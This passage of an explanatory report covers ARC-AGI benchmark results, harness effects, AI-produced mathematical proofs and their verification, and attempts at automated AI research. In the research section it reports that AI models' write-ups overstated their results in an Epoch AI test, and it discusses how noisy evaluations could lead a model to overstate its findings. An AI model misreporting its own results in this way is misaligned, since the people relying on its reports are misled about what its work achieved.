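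|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Thinking longer helped a great deal with the standard harness but made almost no difference with the adapter. With the standard harness, it even lowered the total cost, from about $48,000 to $26,000, because Astra needed fewer actions. Much of the extra thinking there probably went into recovering what the model had already worked out.

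Astra still scored 96.7 percent through the adapter with reasoning set to "none", when there should have been little private reasoning to keep. Compaction, the fuller history or text that Astra wrote openly must therefore explain much of the benefit. The result also makes it unlikely that Astra needs a long hidden search before each move.

Memory and search can still help each other. A player who remembers which theories have failed won't test them again, whereas the wandering models described earlier repeated failed attempts. Frieder's agents for ARC-AGI-3 save confirmed rules, rejected theories and reusable scripts in files they can still use after the model's context runs out. They scored 75.56 percent on the public leaderboard without training on the test games. Frieder attributes the score to many design and training choices together rather than to any single component.

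These findings fit the earlier experiments in which a chain of thought helped by recording results for later steps. In a game that lasts hundreds of moves, losing that record hurts a model's performance even if it reasons well at each move.

### The results of December 2026

The ARC Prize Foundation announced the results of its 2026 competition on December 4. Entrants have to publish their code, and their systems run without internet access on limited hardware, so they can't call the largest commercial models. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, won the ARC-AGI-2 track with 91.25 percent, compared with NVARC's 24.03 percent the year before. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56 percent. The grand prize for that track remains unclaimed.

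For commercial models, Faisal gives scores on ARC-AGI-3 with and without the adapter.

| Model | Standard harness | With adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

The last figure comes from ARC Prize's list of results, which doesn't name the harness, but the figure is far above Fable's standard score. The ranking depends on the set-up, since Fable leads with the standard harness and Astra with the adapter. Even the first prize for research papers went to a paper on memory, in which Alexis Fox and colleagues give the model a complete history of what it saw and did, and let it search that history with code.

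A high score on the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles doesn't guarantee a high score on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7 percent on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55 percent on ARC-AGI-3, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9 percent and 72.44 percent. Different harnesses may explain part of the gap between the models on ARC-AGI-3, but the gap is still a reason not to treat ARC-AGI-2 as a measure of how well a model handles anything new.

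### Reasoning tied to knowledge

ARC Prize had offered an explanation for such gaps in its 2025 analysis, where it wrote that AI reasoning is "tied to model knowledge". On this view, a reasoning model can reliably learn to do a kind of task if it already knows enough about the subject and something can check its answers. A refinement loop helps only when the model has that knowledge.

In 2024, Chollet argued that search over chains lets a model adapt to new tasks. In the later technical report, he and his colleagues accept that reasoning models can adapt to tasks at some distance from what they know, but add the important qualification that this distance is limited. They argue that people are not limited in this way. They offer no experiment to support that comparison, and human experts also tend to reason best about subjects they know.

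The best-known evidence that models have learned about ARC itself comes from a test of Gemini 3 Deep Think. The foundation's prompt gives the grids as digits and mentions neither ARC nor colours, but the model's reasoning included "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours ARC uses for those digits. The model couldn't have inferred this colour code from the digits alone, so it must have learned it from training data.

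The model could have learned the colour code from the public puzzles, which have been online since 2019, or from the many solutions and discussions posted with them, so knowing the code doesn't mean that it had seen the hidden puzzles. The code also doesn't help much with solving a puzzle. The evidence shows that ARC material was in the training data, but not how much it raised the score. Chollet and colleagues say they can't measure the effect. They call it a new kind of overfitting, in which a model trained on enough public puzzles does well on hidden ones because the two sets are too similar.

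The rapid progress on ARC-AGI-3 is only a partial test of this view. ARC Prize expected the games to require new ideas, yet OpenAI's Astra, a commercial language model, scored almost perfectly less than six months after their release. Reasoning could have become more general, or OpenAI could have trained Astra on many similar games. Telling these apart would require testing Astra on a format that appeared after its training ended.

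Chollet still emphasizes adaptation. In the abstract of his workshop talk *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) states that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization". The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that he expects progress from systems that work out solutions to new problems much as human programmers do. Schema and the coding agents in the 2026 competition fit that description well. But companies don't publish how much of the rise in their scores came from better pretraining, so the results can't confirm that pretraining has stopped helping.

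The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes Chollet's response to OpenAI's complaint about the official harness. He objects to harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but concedes that general settings open to every customer, such as keeping the model's reasoning, are acceptable. By this standard, Astra's 99.9 percent is fair, but Schema's scores probably wouldn't count.

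The foundation is now working on ARC-AGI-4, which it hopes to release in early 2027. It is meant to require ideas that nobody has supplied to the solver, whereas a solver could score points on earlier versions by applying known ideas in new ways.

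## Case reports from mathematics and research

In 2026, language models solved hundreds of open problems, mostly in mathematics. Unlike with ARC puzzles, nobody knew the answers beforehand. For two of these results, readers can use public documents to trace where the ideas came from. One is the disproof of the unit distance conjecture, which OpenAI announced in May. The other, completed in November, is a proof of how fast the number of operations needed to multiply two matrices grows with their size.

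### Dots one unit apart

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n dots on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of dots gives n − 1 pairs. A square grid gives about 2n, since nearly every dot has a neighbour to its right and another above it.

A finer grid gives dots in the middle more partners. Suppose one unit equals five grid steps. A dot five steps along a row is at the right distance, and so is a dot three across and four up, because 3² + 4² = 5². Counting every direction, a dot in the middle of the grid has 12 partners instead of 4. If one unit equals √1,105 steps, it has 32.

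The reason is that 1,105 = 5 × 13 × 17, and each of these primes splits into two factors if we also allow numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. For example, 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i). These numbers form a number system that matches the grid, with a + bi as the dot a steps across and b steps up. Multiplying together one factor from each pair gives eight directions, and quarter turns make that 32. Each further prime of this type doubles the number of partners.

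But each further prime also lengthens the distance, so the grid needs many more dots to fit it. Erdős's grid has about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant, so the exponent falls towards 1 as n grows. He conjectured that no arrangement could keep the exponent a fixed amount above 1 as n grows, and most experts agreed.

The model's proof keeps the primes fixed and enlarges the number system instead. In a larger system, an ordinary prime can split into 10 or 1,000 factors, which gives many more directions without a longer distance. The numbers in such a system form a grid in a space of many dimensions. The proof takes those inside a window of fixed size and projects them onto the plane so that the chosen distances equal one.

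The number of dots and the number of partners per dot now grow exponentially with the size of the system. If each enlargement multiplied the dots by 1,000 and the partners per dot by 2, a pattern of n dots would have about n^1.1 pairs. The real gain is smaller. OpenAI (2026) reports that the mathematician Will Sawin later got an exponent of 1.014, but any fixed exponent above 1 refutes the conjecture.

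The members of larger number systems are usually spread more thinly, which would cancel the gain. The proof therefore needs an infinite sequence of systems in which this doesn't happen. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich had shown in the 1960s that such sequences exist.

### How the model got there

*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), by nine mathematicians, traces where the ingredients of the disproof came from. Number theorists knew the endless series of number systems well and had already used such series to build error-correcting codes and to pack spheres. The step that counts directions resembles an earlier argument by Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh. The new element was letting the number system grow without limit in a problem about the plane.

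Sawin, one of the nine, explains why people probably missed this idea. The natural first step is to replace Erdős's number system with another fixed one, but every fixed system gives the same bound, so there is no sign that trying a whole series of them would help. A tree search that scored unfinished ideas by how much they improved the bound, and kept only the best, would have given this one no credit and might well have dropped it.

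Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had briefly looked for a counterexample himself. He thought of systems of growing size, but found them frightening to work with and knew that they often lead nowhere.

According to OpenAI, the proof came from a general-purpose reasoning model that the company was testing on a collection of Erdős's problems. No outside software guided it through proof strategies, and it wrote the mathematics in one go. Arul Shankar read its chain of thought and found that the model spent most of it looking for a counterexample. It went quickly through ideas from many areas until a paragraph that begins "Suppose optimistically that", then worked out the proof methodically from there.

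That is a search within a single chain of reasoning, with the model itself doing the evaluating. Specialists checked the proof only after it was finished, and they also simplified it, for instance by using the factors of one prime where the model had used several primes.

### Eleven products for the price of nine

Multiplying two n-by-n matrices (tables of numbers) by the school method takes n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen cut each matrix into four blocks and found a way to multiply them with seven block products instead of eight. Repeating this inside each block lowers the exponent from 3 to about 2.81. *A Refined Laser Method and Faster Matrix Multiplication* explains that faster methods since the 1980s have relied on an intermediate calculation that takes little computation and is useful for multiplying matrices.

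By August 2026 this approach had lowered the exponent to about 2.371. According to *Matrix Multiplication*, a summary from that month, even broad generalisations of the standard method can't get below about 2.308. OpenAI's October proof reached 9/4, or 2.25, by starting from polynomial multiplication. Within weeks, *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) and *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) had turned the proof into explicit algorithms.

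Pass's version of the starting trick is easy to follow on a small case. A polynomial is in effect a list of numbers. Suppose we want to multiply one list, A, by ten others, P₁ to P₁₀, and every list has three entries. We multiply A by only nine lists, each of which is one P minus the next P shifted by one place. We then shift the nine results by 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 8 places and add them up. Writing z for a shift of one place, we get

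(AP₁ − zAP₂) + (zAP₂ − z²AP₃) + … + (z⁸AP₉ − z⁹AP₁₀) = AP₁ − z⁹AP₁₀

All the middle terms cancel. AP₁ fills the first five places of the sum, so we can read it from the sum. The first of the nine results then gives AP₂, the second gives AP₃, and so on.

So far this saves nothing, because each of the nine lists has four entries instead of three. But the sum has a gap of four empty places between the end of AP₁ and the start of AP₁₀. The method multiplies the entries of an eleventh list by a vanishingly small quantity and adds them to the nine lists. Three entries of that list's product with A land in the gap, where nothing covers them up, and the product's contributions elsewhere are too small to matter. Nine multiplications now give ten full products and a useful part of an eleventh.

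The rest of the proof applies the trick in many variables at once and converts polynomial products into matrix products. If c multiplications give c + 2 results, Pass can reach any exponent above

(3/2) · log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

For c = 10 this is 2.367, already just below the old record. For c = 100 it is 2.261, and it approaches 9/4 as c grows. The algorithm has no practical use because its fixed overhead is enormous. In November OpenAI added a 111-page proof that no method can do better (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). The exponent is therefore exactly 9/4, not 2 as had long been conjectured.

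Cancelling sums and vanishing quantities are old tools, and OpenAI's own argument also relies on a theory that Strassen published in 1988, but the polynomial identity at the start was new. The result lies below the limit for the standard method, so the model can't have reached it just by extending that method. Pass reconstructs the mathematics but not how the model came up with it, so this case is better evidence about the ideas the proof combines than about search.

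### Recombination or invention

The nine mathematicians disagree on how to describe the unit distance proof. Thomas Bloom calls the construction a natural, though far from trivial, generalisation of Erdős's grid, and says it introduces no powerful new geometric tools. He credits the model's patience and its familiarity with a huge range of techniques. Melanie Matchett Wood believes the right experts would have found the counterexample if someone had assembled them and asked for one. Shankar concludes that models are "capable of having original ingenious ideas".

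To make the disagreement measurable, Timothy Gowers suggests judging a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. If the hints amount to k yes-or-no choices and the expert then needs time t, the difficulty is roughly 2^k + t, because someone without the hints could try every combination. Ten choices make 1,024 combinations, and 40 make about a trillion. For the unit distance problem, he thinks the hints would be to look for a counterexample, to generalise Erdős's grid, and to try number systems of growing size with small primes, with perhaps a few more. He guesses that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution to a related Erdős problem would need a much longer list.

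By this measure, recombination and invention differ in degree. Search can substitute for insight when the list of hints is short, and better models or more computation make longer lists feasible. Gowers expected progress to continue, and he wrote before the results of the summer and autumn.

Those later results support both sides. One proof from October shows that the Riemann zeta function, which governs the spacing of the prime numbers, has no zeros in a wide region that mathematicians had been unable to rule out. The proof contains a new technique, but Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math* that the paper containing the proof presents its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. *On OpenAI's sloppiness in citations* says that passages in another manuscript closely resemble a 2016 paper that OpenAI doesn't cite.

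In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) recognises his own 2016 paper as the starting point of an AI proof but says the proof overcomes the limits of his method. OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how waves focus, depends on a newly constructed auxiliary equation, according to 杨 (2026) in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*.

Human proofs also consist mostly of known methods, so using them doesn't by itself make a proof unoriginal. Chollet's argument depends on whether the combination of methods was already in the training text. For the unit distance problem, specialists searched the literature and found nearly all the parts, but not the combination.

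### Attempts, agents and missing failures

The amount of search behind these results varied enormously. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, using roughly 10,000 agents at a cost of millions of dollars (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*). It took 88 hours, according to Awan (2026, *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*). In October the company released papers on 372 more problems and said that most of those results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*).

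Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each October result took $100 to $1,000 of computation. But the model solved only about 9 percent of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI posed. If failures cost as much as successes, the cost per solved problem is about 11 times that estimate. Trying thousands of problems and keeping the solved ones is also a kind of search, even when each attempt is a single chain of reasoning.

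For 42 percent of the October problems, OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to check that the formal statement expresses the original problem. Four days after the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. Checking a proof that has no formal version takes a lot of work. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions*, on an earlier set of research problems, says that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

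OpenAI published the prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the October proofs. Failures are even harder to count. Wood points out that the unit distance result doesn't show how often models have claimed proofs that were wrong. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that Noam Brown has acknowledged that OpenAI tried other major problems without success.

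The case reports also have no control. To isolate the effect of search, someone would have to give the same problems to the same model without long reasoning, and to its pretrained version with an equal amount of computation. The closest thing to a control here is OpenAI's measurement of how often its models solved the unit distance problem with different amounts of computation at test time. But a model can use extra computation to try more ideas or to work out one idea more carefully, and this measurement doesn't separate the two.

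Hints from people can also make these cases harder to interpret. Willison reports that the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had worked on closely related fluid problems for almost a year, with a lot of help from AI, and had a breakthrough in August. Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had rushed to pursue a direction it had learned about from their work. If it had, he and Alpöge had already done part of the search before the first agent started, since knowing which approach works is a very valuable hint in Gowers's sense.

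### Research without a proof checker

In machine-learning research, a model has to train other models and compare them to find out whether an idea works, because it can't tell just by thinking. The research group Epoch AI tested this kind of work in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), in which two models had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After experiments that cost thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. The models' write-ups overstated both results.

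In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions with unpublished answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original researchers rejected both resulting studies.

One explanation for the contrast with mathematics is that proofs can be checked exactly and with little compute. Lean gives the same verdict on a proof every time, while scores from training runs vary by chance. Suppose scores vary by about 1 point from run to run, and a model tries 100 changes that make no real difference. The best will score about 2.5 points above average by luck. To detect a real gain of 1 point reliably, the model would need about 18 runs with the change and 18 without it. This noise could lead a model to pick weak methods and overstate how well they work, although Epoch AI's result doesn't show that it did.

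The evaluator can't be the whole explanation, though, because Lean was equally available for the roughly 3,600 problems that OpenAI's model failed to solve. The unit distance proof didn't need Lean. A capable model can check a mathematical argument reasonably well as it writes, so evaluation in mathematics takes little compute even when it isn't exact.

Epoch AI also tested two newer models that already knew about the human method. They did better, so coming up with the idea was probably part of the difficulty, though the newer models may simply be stronger. They still didn't fully solve the task, which shows that putting the idea into practice was also hard.

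The comparison is also uneven, because the famous proofs are the successes from thousands of attempts, while Kirgis and colleagues tried two questions. A model that solves 9 percent of problems would fail both of two randomly chosen ones about 82 percent of the time, so two rejections are weak evidence that research is harder than mathematics.

An easy-to-run evaluator probably matters most because it allows a model's work to be checked on many problems. OpenAI could pose 4,000 problems because sorting good proofs from bad ones was practical, at least for problems with formal versions. Nobody could run 4,000 open-ended research projects and have specialists read every report. Evaluators may also have helped earlier, during training, since mathematics supplies plenty of problems with checkable answers for reinforcement learning. The results also fit ARC Prize's view that reasoning works best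 where a model already knows the subject well.

### Why the connections came so late

In 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why language models, which had memorised so much human knowledge, hadn't made a single new connection that led to a discovery. He thought a person who knew that much would notice when a drug described in one paper might treat a symptom described in another.

The essayist Gwern Branwen replied in *LLM Daydreaming* (2025) that models do nothing between prompts, whereas people's minds wander and find connections by chance. He proposed a background program that would pick two ideas at random, have a model look for a link between them, and have a second model judge whether the link was worth keeping. Good links would go back into the model's memory, where they could lead to others. Branwen expected this to be expensive because nearly all pairs have no useful link. A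 million ideas form about 500 billion pairs, so even a strict judge would let through many bad ones.

The discoveries of 2026 have made the premise of Patel's question out of date. The unit distance proof, for example, connects two distant fields in a way that specialists hadn't. OpenAI gave the model the problem, so the model didn't find that connection by daydreaming. A stated problem fixes one end of the connection, so a model with a million ideas has a million candidates to consider instead of 500 billion pairs. The problem also provides a test that each candidate has to pass. Shankar saw one idea after another from all over mathematics in the chain of thought, which, within those limits, looks a good deal like Branwen's loop.

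Some evidence suggests that older models could also make connections that nobody had asked them for. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in the summer, includes a proof that non-sofic groups exist, which had been a long-standing open question in group theory. thezvi cites reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable then proved the same result in their ordinary chat interfaces, and argues that the main obstacle is often asking the right question.

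This fits Branwen's diagnosis that models fail to make connections when unprompted. But it doesn't explain why the models of 2023 made no such discoveries even when people asked. They probably couldn't yet reason well enough to turn a promising idea into a proof.
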